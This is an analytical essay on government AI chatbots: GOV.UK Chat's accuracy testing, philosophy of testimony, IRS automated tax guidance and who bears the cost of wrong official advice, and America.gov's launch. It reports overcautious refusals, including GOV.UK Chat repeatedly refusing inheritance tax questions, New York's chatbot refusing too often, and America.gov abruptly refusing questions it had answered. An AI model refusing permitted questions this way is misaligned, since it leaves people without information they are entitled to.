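GDS built the prototype in 2023 and invited 1,000 people to try it. The answers were less accurate than GDS expects the website to be, and a few contained invented information. Two public pilots followed. The first began in November 2024, with links on some of the website's business pages, and 10,136 people asked 23,838 questions. The second ran for four weeks in autumn 2025 in a test version of the app, where 641 people asked 2,670 questions.

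Subject experts and automated tools scored the answers. For the automated scoring, GDS collected questions with ideal answers and had a language model judge how well the assistant's answers matched them. Staff also read real conversations, scoring 1,084 pairs of questions and answers from the first pilot and reviewing the answers to 1,338 questions from the second. They counted an answer as accurate only if it met every standard that GDS applies to published pages. Accuracy rose from 76 per cent in the first measurement to 90 per cent in the latest, which *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* attributes to the work of GDS's data scientists and to better underlying models.

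That demanding definition makes the 90 per cent more impressive. Many of the failures were partial answers, which are often less harmful than false ones. But the assistant answered only 88 per cent of the questions within its scope. If the accuracy figure covers only those it answered, it gave accurate answers to about 79 in every 100 questions within its scope.

The 90 per cent is also an average over all topics. Tax is one of the subjects people ask about most, and in May 2026 the Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG), a British body that helps people on low incomes with tax, put a series of common tax questions to the assistant. LITRG's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026) reports that accuracy seemed lower than 90 per cent, though with a much smaller sample.

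Baroness Lloyd of Effra, a minister, told Parliament in March 2026 that the government assessed the assistant through "structured user testing and independent evaluation", according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). But when GDS describes how it scored accuracy, it mentions only its own staff and experts from other departments, including the tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC). They are well qualified to judge the answers, but they work for the government, which runs the assistant.

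User satisfaction is a poor substitute for such scoring. In the 2023 test, nearly 70 per cent of 157 survey respondents found the assistant useful and just under 65 per cent were satisfied with it. In the app pilot the figures were 73 and 64 per cent, apparently of the 45 survey responses that GDS analysed. The samples were small and the groups were different, but satisfaction hardly changed while accuracy improved a great deal, as one would expect if users can't tell most wrong answers from right ones.

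GDS released the assistant in the app without publicity on 26 March 2026 and launched it officially on 14 May. By then more than 7,800 people had asked over 15,000 questions, and GDS's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026) reports that the assistant was performing as well as in the pilot. The app had 563,000 registered users that week, according to Civil Service World.

### What users took the crown to mean

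While designing the first public version, GDS showed people different logos, colours and layouts to find out which ones mattered to them. GDS's *How we're designing GOV.UK Chat* (2024) reports that users took the website's crown logo as a sign that the tool was trustworthy. Some believed the answers could not be wrong, because the information came from GOV.UK. Others thought an answer would be wrong only if they had made a mistake in asking the question, or that they would notice any error.

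GDS spent months improving its warning about inaccurate answers. It first put the warning on the start page and then on a page of its own, but neither worked well enough. It then switched to a series of timed messages explaining that language models can present false information confidently, and users had to choose between "I understand" and "tell me more". After these changes, just under 80 per cent of research participants understood that the assistant could give inaccurate information. This was much higher than in earlier tests, although GDS had asked the question slightly differently in those.

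Some of the design may have worked against the warning. GDS gave the assistant a friendly-faced avatar and put an emoji in its welcome message, partly to show that it was an informal experiment. But Heersmink, de Rooij and colleagues, in *A phenomenology and epistemology of large language models*, cite research suggesting that people trust chatbots more when they seem more human. They argue that users should match their trust to how trustworthy a system is, and that fluent conversation makes this harder because users cannot see how the system works. The designers later removed the avatar from the messages, though only to save space on small screens, according to GDS's *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app* (2026). They also cut the three introductory messages to one, which follows three short screens on the assistant's purpose, the risk of mistakes and the use of people's data.

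The users who thought official answers could not be wrong were mistaken, but their reasoning was understandable. They assumed that an answer is as reliable as its source, and many philosophers have held a similar view about testimony.

### Passing on what a source knows

On the traditional view, testimony passes on knowledge the speaker already has. Graham and Bachman (2019), in *Counterexamples to Testimonial Transmission*, divide this view into two principles. The first is that if a speaker knows something, a hearer who believes it on her word will normally come to know it too. The second is that if the speaker does not know it, the hearer cannot come to know it from her. They compare the hearer to someone who has no money to pay his bar bill. A friend can pay it for him, but only if the friend has money.

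Burge compared testimony to memory. Someone who looked up a train time this morning and remembers it this afternoon has no new evidence for it, but her belief keeps whatever warrant it had when she read the timetable. Burge thought testimony could likewise pass a belief from one person to another with its warrant unchanged.

If every speaker in a chain must know what she passes on, people may be unable to learn from GOV.UK Chat. The officials who wrote a page on rental income know the rules, but it is doubtful whether the language model knows anything. Lackey's best-known counterexample suggests that speakers may not need this knowledge. Stella, the creationist schoolteacher whom Lackey also used against the knowledge norm of assertion, teaches from reliable books that modern humans evolved from *Homo erectus*. Her pupils seem to learn this from her, although she does not believe it and so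 does not know it. Lackey concludes that learning from a speaker depends on the reliability of her statements, whatever she believes.

Paul Faulkner replied that Stella passes on what biologists know, so somebody earlier in the chain must have the knowledge even if the last speaker does not. Carter and Nickel, in *On Testimony and Transmission*, designed a case to defeat this weaker principle too. A devout physicist observes a particle that his religion says does not exist. Two equally devout physicists repeat the experiment and confirm the result, a journal publishes it, and Stella teaches it. Neither Stella nor the physicists believe that the particle exists. Her pupils nevertheless seem to learn that it does, although nobody before them knew it.

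Burge answered in 2013 that the chain as a whole can contain knowledge that none of its members has. Carter and Nickel worry that this is dogmatic. They note that people learn from scientific instruments that report readings in ordinary sentences, without supposing that the instruments know what they report, and ask why human testimony should be different.

Robert Audi raised another objection to Stella's case. If she would teach whatever her school required, true or false, then her word alone is not a safe basis for belief. If the pupils also know that the school requires only what is true, they may have knowledge, but it no longer rests entirely on testimony. Carter and Nickel reply that this would disqualify almost everything people learn in classrooms. For someone using an official channel, knowledge that rests only partly on testimony is good enough. He wants to know whether he owes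 tax, and it is better if part of his reason for believing the answer is evidence that the government tests its assistant properly.

So the model's lack of beliefs need not prevent people from learning from it. Faulkner's principle fits GOV.UK Chat quite well, since officials at the start of the chain know the rules. But Stella's pupils learn from her only because she reports her sources faithfully. If she misread one page in ten and sounded equally confident every time, it would be much less clear that they knew what she told them, even when she was right.

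In an example from Carter and Nickel, Rupert has lost his voice, so his eight-year-old son Ian rings their internet provider and repeats its instructions without understanding them, and Rupert fixes the connection. A defender of the traditional view can treat Ian like an answering machine and say that Rupert learned from the provider. Ordinary search software resembles Ian because it shows people the official page unchanged. GOV.UK Chat differs because it chooses passages, decides which parts matter and rewords them, and it could change the meaning at each step.

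The other principle also has counterexamples, in which the speaker knows something but the hearer doesn't learn it. In one that Graham and Bachman take from Fred Dretske, George can always recognize a Médoc, a kind of Bordeaux, but wrongly thinks that Chianti is a Bordeaux too. After drinking a Médoc, he tells a friend that he had a Bordeaux. George knows this, but Dretske thinks the friend cannot learn it from him, because George would have said the same thing after drinking Chianti.

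The Low Incomes Tax Reform Group found an answer with the same weakness. It asked GOV.UK Chat whether someone who gave a house to their sister would owe capital gains tax, a tax on the increase in an asset's value. The assistant said no. But the law generally treats such a gift as a sale at market value, so the tax bill may be large. Gifts between husband and wife are normally exempt, so the same answer about a wife would be right, and a correct official page would support it. But a husband could hardly learn the rule from an assistant that gave the same answer whether the house went to a wife or a sister.

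### Burge on computers

Burge thought that people could be entitled to rely on computers as well as on each other. His main example was the four-colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in the 1970s with a computer, and the proof was too long for anyone to check by hand. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*, by Duede and Davey, presents Burge's argument as resting on the fact that the program simply automated human forms of mathematical reasoning. Burge concluded that Appel and Haken knew the theorem a priori, meaning that their warrant did not rest on observation, just as if they had worked through the steps themselves.

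Duede and Davey agree with Burge about that program, but think modern language models are harder to treat this way because nobody can look inside one and confirm that it reached its answer by steps a mathematician would recognize. For mathematics, they propose adding a program that checks proofs by familiar methods, so that people can rely on the checker even though the model that produced the proof is opaque.

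The government already has tools that resemble Appel and Haken's program, in that they apply rules written by people. These include GOV.UK's calculators for maternity pay and for Stamp Duty, a tax on buying property. GOV.UK Chat refers users to these calculators when they are relevant, which is probably the safest way to handle a question about amounts. The answers it drafts itself have no equivalent of a proof checker. A second language model can compare a draft with the official page, as GDS's testing tools do, but it may miss the same exception as the first. The case for believing a draft therefore rests mainly on how often such drafts are right.

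### Where an answer can lose its support

An answer can go wrong at several points even if every official page is correct. The search looks for passages with a similar meaning and may find the wrong page, and GDS accepts that it still mishandles some unusual cases. Someone who asks about a grant in Scotland might receive an accurate summary of a similar grant in England. The right material may also be missing from the collection. According to Tax Adviser's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026), the assistant does not use HMRC's manuals, which explain the tax rules in much more detail than the general guidance.

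Omission is a more common problem, judging by GDS's account of the assistant's inaccurate answers. The consumer organisation Which? tested the assistant with a question about tax on rental income. The answer correctly explained that landlords pay income tax on rent, that the first £1,000 is tax-free, and that new landlords must register by 5 October. It also gave the income levels at which landlords have to report. But it left out that they must choose between the £1,000 allowance and deducting their actual expenses.

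Suppose a landlord receives £12,000 in rent and has £4,000 of allowable expenses. If she deducts the expenses, she pays tax on £8,000. If she reads that the first £1,000 is tax-free and deducts that too, she will declare only £7,000 and, at a 20 per cent tax rate, pay £200 too little. Everything she read was true, and the page behind the answer would have confirmed that the £1,000 allowance exists, but nothing on it supported her belief that she could deduct both.

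The same answer left out that mortgage interest is not a simple deductible expense, and that new digital reporting rules had applied since April 2026 to landlords with income above £50,000. When the tester asked about the digital rules directly, the assistant explained them in detail, with the thresholds and dates. The information was in its collection, but a landlord who had never heard of the rules would not have known to ask.

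An answer can also mislead by combining pages. GDS's *GOV.UK has entered the chat* (2025) presents combining pages as one of the assistant's main attractions. A new parent who asks what help is available can get a single answer that draws on the tax authority, the benefits department and the education department. Suppose that one page describes help with childcare, another describes a different kind of help, and only a third explains that a family cannot claim both. If the search misses the third page, the answer may suggest that the parent can claim both. Burge's idea of knowledge spread along a chain does not support this answer, because people in the chain know each scheme but nobody has checked the combination.

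The last difficulty is applying a rule to a particular person. The Low Incomes Tax Reform Group tested the assistant with a question from someone with a pension of £33,000, who wanted to know whether they would have to repay their winter fuel payment. The answer began, "No, you do not need to give back your winter fuel payment." People have to repay it if their total taxable income is above £35,000, so a pensioner with another £3,000 from renting out a room might well owe the money. The official page supports the answer only for people whose income is below the limit, and the assistant had no evidence that this pensioner's total income was.

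The answer did go on to suggest checking the threshold, and the pensioner would know about the other income. When asked a similar question, whether someone with £5,000 of bank interest had to file a tax return, the assistant gave the correct £10,000 threshold and explained that other circumstances could still require one. Which? found that it was sometimes too cautious instead, repeatedly refusing to explain how to reduce inheritance tax, which is annoying but doesn't mislead anyone.

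Small error rates at each step add up, even if the source pages are perfect and no single step looks unreliable. If a system had a 97 per cent chance of getting each of four steps right (finding the page, including the conditions, combining the material and applying it to the person), and the failures were unrelated, only about 89 per cent of answers would be right at all four steps.

### When it pays to check

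A user who asks several questions is more likely to get a wrong answer than the 90 per cent figure suggests. If each answer has a 90 per cent chance of being correct and the errors are independent, the chance that five answers are all correct is 0.9⁵, or about 59 per cent. People in the app pilot asked about four questions each on average, and someone who is having a baby or starting a business could easily ask five.

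The errors are probably not independent. If the assistant handles some topics badly, wrong answers will tend to cluster, so more than 59 per cent of people who ask five questions will get five right answers. But people who get one wrong answer will be more likely to get several, and those answers may seem to confirm each other.

Checking every answer would be safe but slow. Let L be what a user loses by acting on a wrong answer, and C what they lose in time and effort by checking it. At 90 per cent accuracy, the expected loss from relying on an unchecked answer is L/10. If checking would catch any error, skipping the check makes sense only if L/10 is less than C.

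Suppose checking takes 15 minutes and the user values his time at £20 an hour, so C is £5. He should then check any answer that could cost him more than £50 if wrong. He could reasonably believe the assistant about a nearby office's opening hours, but the landlord with £200 at stake should check. If accuracy on her topic were only 80 per cent, she should check whenever an error would cost more than £25.

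This calculation is hard to make in practice because users seldom know how accurate the assistant is on their topic, and they may not know what an error would cost. A landlord who has never heard of the digital reporting rules cannot estimate the penalty for breaking them. The calculation also assumes that checking would reveal any error. If reading the linked pages would reveal only half of the errors, checking saves half as much, and at the same £5 cost it is worthwhile only when an error would cost more than £100. Poor links can therefore make it rational not to check, even though the risk from a wrong answer is unchanged.

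### What the links can and cannot repair

The links were first added so that developers could see which pages the assistant had used. GDS made them a permanent feature after finding that people in its tests followed them to read more or to reassure themselves. They are an improvement on New York's chatbot, which often supplied no links. They also let a user avoid the philosophical problem, because someone who reads the rule on the official page no longer has to take the assistant's word for it.

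A link helps most when the answer contradicts the linked page. Someone planning to give his sister a house could quickly discover the mistake if the link led to the rules on gifts. A link also works fairly well when the assistant has misapplied a rule. The pensioner, for example, knows her own income and only needs to see that the limit applies to all of it.

Links are much less useful when an answer leaves something out. The landlord would have to notice that a rule was missing even though every sentence in the answer was true. If the rule is on the linked page, she may find it by reading the whole page, which she was hoping to avoid. If it is on a page the search did not find, the link will not take her there. A link can make things worse when the search has found the wrong page. The person in Scotland who follows it will see that the answer matches an official page about the English grant,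 and will probably feel more confident in the answer.

Links can increase trust even when nobody follows them. GDS found that users treated the source pages as a sign of credibility. That is reasonable up to a point, since a company or government that shows its sources makes its errors easier to find. But every answer has links, including the wrong answers, so their presence does not help a user tell which answers to believe.

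The transparency record nevertheless relies heavily on the links. Under the heading "Human review", it states that users will see which pages informed the answer and are encouraged to check them. Readers would normally expect that heading to describe what officials do. GDS staff do review samples of conversations, and automated monitoring now flags possible problems for them, but only after people have received the answers. Only the user can review an answer before acting on it, and he asked because he did not know the rules.

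The terms of use, GDS's *GOV.UK Chat* (2025), are blunter: "You are responsible for checking the accuracy of GOV.UK Chat's answers." The government's press release for the launch, *Millions to get faster, easier access to government support*, promised "clear, reliable answers instantly" and an end to trawling through thousands of pages. That promise is hard to reconcile with the terms, because checking an answer properly means reading at least some of those pages, and a user who doesn't check is relying on something the government has told him to verify. Which? thinks the repeated warnings would also make it difficult to cite the assistant's error as a reason for cancelling a tax penalty.

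GDS could take over more of this work. The assistant can already ask for clarification when a question is ambiguous, and could use the same feature to ask the pensioner whether she has any other income before telling her that she owes nothing. It could also begin its answer with the condition, so that people who read only the first line would see it. Showing the exact official sentence beside each claim would make contradictions easier to spot, but would help little if the search had missed a rule. GDS explains that the assistant covers too many topics for fixes aimed at particular questions, so correcting individual answers as complaints arrive is not realistic, and every improvement has to work across all of the government's guidance.

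## American and British tax offices and who pays for wrong advice

GOV.UK Chat's terms make users responsible for checking its answers, so a user who acts on a wrong one normally bears the cost. American taxpayers have been in a similar position since 2010, when the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) put its Interactive Tax Assistant online. Through this tool, the IRS can tell taxpayers that an expense is deductible and later penalize them for deducting it.

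### A tool that makes the law look simple

The IRS built the first version of the tool in 2008 for its telephone staff, who had been giving callers conflicting answers from printed publications. A taxpayer using the public version picks a topic and answers a series of fixed questions. As Lawsky explains in *The Automated Legal Guidance Effect*, such programs use people's answers to choose prewritten text. Agency staff vet the text in advance, so the tool cannot make up a rule as a language model can. The tool covered 55 topics in January 2021 and received more than five million visits in 2020, about twice as many as in a normal year.

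In *Automated Agencies*, the law professors Joshua Blank and Leigh Osofsky (2023) found that the tool was often accurate on simple matters such as filing deadlines, but gave simplified answers that departed from the law when a question was even slightly harder. They call this "simplexity", which they define in *Simplexity* (2025) as a government explaining the law in clear and simple terms without pointing out its complexity or changing the law to remove it.

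In one example, a car salesman who wants to become a manager at his dealership uses the tool to find out whether he can deduct the cost of an MBA. One question is whether he needs the degree to meet the minimum educational requirements of his trade. He answers no, because the dealership does not require its managers to have one. After a few more questions, he gets the answer that the expenses are deductible. The IRS has often challenged such deductions in court, winning some cases and losing others, but the answer leaves this out, and none of the questions is about why he is taking the course.

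A leaflet could mislead him in the same way, but Blank and Osofsky argue in a 2020 article that simplexity is more powerful in an automated tool, partly because the answer is personal. The salesman has described his own situation and received what looks like a decision about it.

Simplified answers can also lead people to pay tax they may not owe. In another example, a university offers a student a swimming scholarship on condition that she competes and helps with fundraising. The tool asks her parents how much of the scholarship is payment for services. They answer "All", and it tells them the scholarship is taxable. Under the IRS's own published ruling, the tax treatment depends on whether the university could cancel the award if she became unable to compete, which the tool does not ask.

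Officials who run such tools at several agencies told Blank and Osofsky that users do not read long answers, and their usability tests supported this. An answer listing every exception would help few people, but one more sentence could tell the salesman that courts disagree about MBAs. Blank and Osofsky recommend that agencies warn users when the law is unsettled. They also found that officials thought people should not rely on the tools but showed little concern that people might be doing so anyway.

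Their later book, also called *Automated Agencies*, acknowledges that the tools save agencies effort and are easy to use. But Blank and Osofsky (2025) argue that the tools can mislead the public and that agencies often make this problem worse. In a summary of the book, they conclude that people misled by the tools should have certain legal protections.

### Generative AI at the IRS

The IRS has since introduced generative AI mainly for its own staff. PYMNTS's *IRS Expands AI Use as Staffing Gaps Raise Risk* reports that agents can use it to draft audit reports and document requests, which they then review. The IRS's 2026 AI policy forbids staff to use AI for binding decisions about taxpayers' rights without proper oversight, or for messages to taxpayers without "appropriate validation".

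The agency wants to use AI more. It cut more than a quarter of its workforce in 2025, and by October 2026 its chief was promoting an "AI-first IRS" (Heckman, 2026, *Tax chief pushes 'AI-first IRS' to get more out of agency's workforce*). In November it was piloting an AI tool to take over routine work on possible fraud cases (Bracken, 2026, *IRS eyes agentic AI tool to help staffers process potential fraud cases*).

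The IRS's chatbot for people with unpaid tax or missing returns still gives preprogrammed replies. The Treasury's inspector general for tax administration (TIGTA) tested it in March 2025. According to TIGTA's *Opportunities Exist to Improve the Quality of Chat Applications* (2026), the chatbot failed to recognize or responded inadequately to 44 of 53 search terms, and some of its replies contained computer code. The IRS had never assessed its accuracy. The agency asked users whether the chatbot had helped and told them it was collecting their feedback to improve the service, but officials admitted to the auditors that nobody collected or reviewed the responses.

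Taxpayers who go to an office instead may do no better. Cohn (2026), in *IRS Taxpayer Assistance Centers provided wrong answers*, reports that staff at IRS walk-in centres gave incorrect advice about tax law in nearly half of inspectors' visits. Wrong official advice is common enough, then, that it matters who pays for it.

### What an American taxpayer can claim

In 1945, the Merrill brothers, who farmed in Idaho, applied to a government corporation to insure 460 acres of spring wheat. They told its local agents that they were reseeding 400 of those acres, which they had earlier planted with winter wheat. The agents assured them that the whole crop was insurable. Drought then destroyed most of it, and the corporation refused to pay for the reseeded wheat because a regulation in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, excluded it.

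In Federal Crop Insurance Corporation v. Merrill (1947), the US Supreme Court ruled 5–4 for the corporation. The majority held that people who deal with the government take the risk that its agents are exceeding their authority, and that publication in the Federal Register binds everyone, including people who never read it. Justice Robert Jackson dissented, writing that a farmer who tried to keep up with the Federal Register "would never get time to plant any crops".

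Charles Richmond, a retired Navy welder with poor eyesight, received a disability pension that he would lose if he earned too much. In 1986 he had the chance to work extra hours as a school bus driver, and he asked a Navy personnel office how much he could earn. A specialist there told him that he would lose the pension only if he exceeded the limit two years in a row, and gave him an official form that repeated this. But Congress had shortened the period to one year in 1982. Richmond took the work and lost six months of his pension, worth $3,993.

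The Supreme Court ruled against Richmond in OPM v. Richmond (1990). Under the Constitution, money may leave the Treasury only if Congress has authorized the payment, and no statute authorized this one. The Court reasoned that if an official's mistake could create a right to payment, officials could in effect spend money that Congress had not granted. The argument is strong on who controls public money, but the ruling leaves the whole loss with the person who had tried to find out the rule.

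Richmond's case concerned a payment from the government, and the Court left open whether extreme circumstances might justify a different result in other cases. Taxpayers have gained little from this, because courts have held that informal statements by the IRS cannot change what the tax statutes require. A claim like Moffatt's against Air Canada would also fail, because the statute that lets people sue the federal government for negligence excludes claims for misrepresentation.

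The IRS must, however, cancel a penalty caused by wrong written advice if an IRS officer or employee gave the advice in reply to a specific written request, and the taxpayer supplied adequate and accurate information and reasonably relied on the advice. The Interactive Tax Assistant hardly meets these conditions, because its answers come from a program and the taxpayer only chooses from its options. A taxpayer who types out the facts in a live chat with an IRS employee has a better argument.

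Taxpayers can also defend themselves against a negligence penalty by showing a "reasonable basis" for what they claimed. Blank and Osofsky point out that this basis must come from a fixed list of authorities, which excludes the tool and the rest of the IRS website. The list includes court decisions, so a lawyer could defend the salesman by citing cases that other MBA students won, but not by citing the answer the IRS gave him.

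A broader defence covers taxpayers who acted in good faith and with reasonable cause. In 2021 the IRS announced that reasonable reliance on the FAQs on its website could count towards this defence. A user of the tool could ask for the same treatment, and would be wise to save the questions and the answer.

Suppose the salesman deducts $20,000 of tuition, his tax rate is 22 per cent and the IRS successfully challenges the deduction. He owes $4,400 in tax, plus interest, regardless of the tool's answer. The usual penalty is 20 per cent of the unpaid tax, or $880, and he can ask the IRS to waive it. He cannot recover tuition he spent only because of the tool's answer.

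Blank and Osofsky would let users of automated tools defend themselves against penalties by showing that they relied on the tool's answers. If a tool makes a general statement that does not depend on the user's responses, they would also bind the agency to it when the user's reliance was reasonable. The distinction is sensible because an agency can check a general statement once for everybody, whereas a personal answer may be wrong because the user misunderstood a question.

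### When wrong advice binds the British tax authority

British law is more generous in principle. Public authorities must sometimes honour a "legitimate expectation" they have created, even if the law would otherwise require something else. But according to Practical Law's *Taxation and protection for legitimate expectation* (2014), a taxpayer's starting expectation is only that he will pay what the statute requires, and he must prove that he was entitled to expect anything else.

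The leading case, MFK Underwriting, decided by the High Court in 1989 and reported in 1990, concerned bonds whose value rose with inflation. Investors and their advisers had asked officials how the Inland Revenue, HMRC's predecessor, would tax the increase, and understood from the replies that it would count as a capital gain. The Revenue later treated it as income. Lord Justice Bingham ruled against the investors. He held that a taxpayer who wants to rely on such a reply must have put "all his cards face upwards on the table", and that the reply must have been clear, unambiguous and "devoid of relevant qualification". Jackson had complained in Merrill that the duty to deal carefully should not be "a one-way street". Bingham used the same phrase to argue that taxpayers owe officials fair dealing too.

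HMRC's *ADML1300*, a page of its internal manual, turns these principles into six tests. Wrong advice binds HMRC only if it passes all of them:

1. The taxpayer made it plain that he wanted fully considered advice, and what he would use it for.
2. He provided all the relevant information.
3. HMRC's advice was "clear, unambiguous and without qualification".
4. He acted on it.
5. Applying the law correctly would leave him worse off than if HMRC had given the right advice at the start.
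6. Applying it would be so unfair as to be an abuse of power.

Suppose a man asks the GOV.UK app whether he will owe capital gains tax if he gives his sister a house. He gets the same wrong answer as the Low Incomes Tax Reform Group's testers, gives her the house and receives a bill for £20,000. He would probably fail the tests about his request, because he typed one sentence and left out most of the facts. He would pass the test of detriment only if he could show that he would have acted differently had he known the rule, since otherwise he would have owed the £20,000 anyway. Pinsent Masons' *Court says inaccurate guidance not binding because no proof of serious detriment* describes a taxpayer that lost in the Court of Appeal for a similar reason.

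Even if he passed the other tests, he would probably lose because of the app's repeated warnings. HMRC could argue that every answer in the app is qualified, and that nobody can reasonably expect it to honour an answer they were told to check. The man could reply that a general warning attached to every answer is not a *relevant* qualification, because it doesn't deal with gifts to sisters. That is a reasonable argument about what the answer meant, but a weaker one about what he was entitled to expect, especially if the answer linked to the correct rule.

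He would have another problem, because the Government Digital Service, not HMRC, runs the assistant. The manual also does not clearly cover the assistant's answers. HMRC's *ADML1100* applies the tests to advice about a particular person's affairs and leaves misleading published guidance to other teams, and an answer that software writes for one user resembles both.

Even a taxpayer with a good case may struggle to bring it. Mondaq's *HMRC's guidance* explains that tax tribunals do not usually decide whether HMRC must follow its guidance, so the main remedy is judicial review in the High Court, which few people would pursue over a few hundred pounds. Under HMRC's *ADML2000*, a taxpayer who wins is protected only for the past and must follow the correct rule from then on.

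A tribunal can cancel a penalty if the taxpayer had a reasonable excuse, and clear advice from an official who knew all the facts can be one. But BKL's *Are we mad?* describes a Mr Kirkman, who relied on telephone advice but lost his case because he could not give the date of the call. Users of the app have a written record, but according to Which?, the app keeps the conversation for only 90 days and the government keeps its own log for 12 months. Someone who asks in June 2026 about income for the 2026–27 tax year need not file a return until January 2028, when both records will be gone. Taking a screenshot, as Moffatt did, would preserve the evidence.

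### Whether the institution has given its word

So taxpayers in both countries can act on an official answer and find that the tax office will not stand by it. On the assurance view of testimony, this seems to threaten their reason for believing the answer. Richard Moran, who defended the view in a 2005 paper, distinguishes telling people something from giving them evidence of it. If a man leaves muddy boots in the hall, his wife can infer that he has been in the garden. If he tells her so, he also takes responsibility for its being true, which Moran thinks gives her a different kind of reason to believe it.

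Edward Hinchman, also writing in 2005, describes telling as an invitation to trust. A hearer who accepts can become entitled to believe what he is told, if the speaker is in fact trustworthy. This explains why a speaker feels slighted when a friend checks what he said, and why the friend feels let down if the speaker was careless with the truth.

In Robert Brandom's commitment account of assertion, a person who asserts something commits to justifying it if challenged. She also lets others repeat it on her authority, and if they are challenged, they can refer the challenger back to her.

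None of these philosophers thinks a speaker must promise to pay for her mistakes. A friend who gives someone the wrong train time owes him a correction and an apology, but not usually a taxi fare. An institution can therefore vouch for its answers without offering compensation, as long as it accepts responsibility in some other way, perhaps by explaining and correcting them.

The IRS falls short even of this. Brandom's account suggests that if an auditor challenges the salesman's deduction, the salesman should be able to refer the auditor to whoever told him he could take it. But the IRS's answer does not settle the matter, even though the auditor also works for the IRS.

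One could conclude that the IRS never gave its word, or that it gave its word and broke it. Everyday promises suggest how to decide, because whether someone has made a promise depends on what the listener could reasonably take him to be committing to at the time. A friend who offers a lift to the airport has promised it, even if he privately has no intention of turning up, unless he adds "don't count on it".

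The IRS invited taxpayers to trust its tool. It advertised the tool on Twitter as having answers to tax-law questions, and the tool displayed its conclusion under the heading "Answers". Few users would know that the regulations on penalties exclude it. The British government was more cautious, because its app tells users to check the answers. But it also promised the public clear and reliable answers, so it invited people's trust while declining much of the responsibility that normally comes with doing so.

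### Why a refund does not make a belief better supported

Users may have no more reason to believe a tax office's chatbot if the office pays for the chatbot's mistakes. Suppose two tax offices run chatbots that each answer 90 per cent of questions correctly, and only one office repays users for losses caused by wrong answers. Repayment makes it safer for that office's users to act on an answer, but users of both chatbots have the same 10 per cent chance of being misled.

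A refund can even leave people with more false beliefs. The landlord who stood to lose £200 by acting on a wrong answer had an expected loss of £20 at 90 per cent accuracy, so checking was worth £5 of her time. If the government repaid 80 per cent of such losses, her expected loss would fall to £4 and she could sensibly stop checking. She would be better off financially but would miss errors she would previously have caught.

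Moran could object that this treats assurance as evidence, when he argued that it is a different kind of reason. But someone who asks whether he owes tax wants a true answer, and Moran accepts that an assurance gives a good reason for belief only if the speaker is in a position to offer it, which includes being reliable. An unreliable chatbot is not in that position, even if its owner compensates users for wrong answers. Lackey's eavesdropper, who receives no assurance but still learns something, suggests that a reliable speaker's word can be enough without a guarantee. A user may therefore have compensation without warrant for believing the answer, or the reverse.

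### Whether liability makes answers more accurate

The best reply is that liability improves accuracy indirectly. An institution that pays for its mistakes has a financial reason to find them, and it learns of a specific wrong answer from each compensation claim.

A guarantee to compensate users for wrong answers can also be evidence that a chatbot is reliable. Suppose a chatbot gives 100,000 answers a year and each wrong one costs the user £50. Full compensation would cost £100,000 if 2 per cent of the answers were wrong, but £1 million if 20 per cent were. An institution that knows its chatbot is poor has much more reason not to offer the guarantee, so a user who hears of one can reasonably become more confident in the answers. This inference is weaker for a government than for a company, because government officials would be paying with public money.

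In his opinion for the Court in Richmond, Justice Anthony Kennedy predicted instead that a government liable for its employees' statements would give out less information, and that people who could not afford private advice would suffer most. A developer can easily restrict what a chatbot gives out by instructing it to refuse any question that looks risky. New York's chatbot began to refuse too often even without any liability for its answers.

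Liability could also distort the answers that remain. Tax Adviser's *Critical importance* points out that taxpayers only need to rely on wrong guidance when it gives them a lower bill than the law does. If the guidance made the swimmer's parents pay too much, they would have no penalty to contest and might never learn of the mistake. A tax office liable only for answers that set the bill too low could reduce its costs by telling people to pay whenever the law was unclear.

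The audit of the IRS fits the claim that agencies neglect errors they do not pay for, since the agency made its live chat service permanent without assessing its effectiveness. But the audit does not compare the IRS with an agency that does pay. After the auditors reported broken links and inadequate responses in the chatbot, the IRS told them it had fixed these problems, which suggests that inspection can lead to some corrections without liability.

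An experiment could provide the missing comparison. In the United States, Congress would probably have to authorize compensation, but the IRS could begin by promising to waive penalties for people who relied on its answers. It could make this promise for a randomly chosen half of its topics. Independent examiners would test the tool with questions the agency had not seen, once before the promise and again a year later, and compare the change in error rate between the two sets of topics.

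If the promise cut errors from 10 per cent to 5 per cent while errors on the other topics stayed at 10 per cent, the examiners would need about 430 questions in each set to have a four in five chance of detecting the difference. They would need more if errors clustered on a few topics. They should also count refusals and answers that set the tax too high, because otherwise the agency could improve its score by answering fewer questions or telling more people to pay.

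## America.gov and answers that change without notice

Examiners who test an official tool twice can interpret a difference in its answers only if they know what else changed between the tests. Ordinary users rarely know this. On 29 September 2026 the White House launched America.gov, a chatbot that answers questions about the whole federal government. Within hours it refused some questions it had answered earlier that day. The next day it answered them for some people and not for others, and nobody outside the government could tell why.

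### One chatbot for the federal government

America.gov promises "simple answers only from official government sources", as Gounder reports in *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions*. Users type or speak a question and receive a short reply with links to the official pages it draws on. *The US government now has an AI chatbot* (Oberoi, 2026) reports that the site uses more than 29,000 sources and that people can upload letters from agencies and ask about them. The site describes itself as politically neutral and advises visitors to double-check important information.

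*America.gov AI chatbot contradicted Trump, then dodged politics* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House's National Design Studio built America.gov and that the General Services Administration (GSA), a federal agency, runs it. The site uses two language models, Google's Gemini and Elon Musk's Grok. For now it only gives information, but from 2027 people should be able to use it to apply for passports and enrol in Medicare, the public health insurance for older Americans. An executive order that President Trump signed at the launch covers online services with more than 100,000 users a year, but not tax filing, the Department of War or the intelligence agencies.

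*Watch Trump's new chatbot debunk his lies* (Legum, 2026) quotes a speech in which Trump presented the chatbot as a replacement for searching through "tens of thousands of terrible government websites". If the plan succeeds, many people will read what the chatbot writes about official pages instead of the pages themselves.

### Two days of answers

Associated Press (AP) reporters tried the chatbot on launch day, and ABC News published their account in *Trump touts America.gov, but government-sourced AI answers undercut many statements* (2026). When asked about the 2020 election, the chatbot said official sources did not show that widespread fraud had changed the outcome. It said the Constitution bars anyone from being elected president more than twice, and that Trump had already won twice. It attributed recent global warming largely to human greenhouse-gas emissions. Trump told the launch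 audience that he was the first president to forgo a salary, but the chatbot named George Washington, Herbert Hoover and John F. Kennedy as earlier examples.

The refusals began while Trump was still speaking. When the reporters asked again about the 2020 election, the chatbot replied that it couldn't answer "political questions". It gave the same response when they asked whether Trump had been impeached or convicted of felonies.

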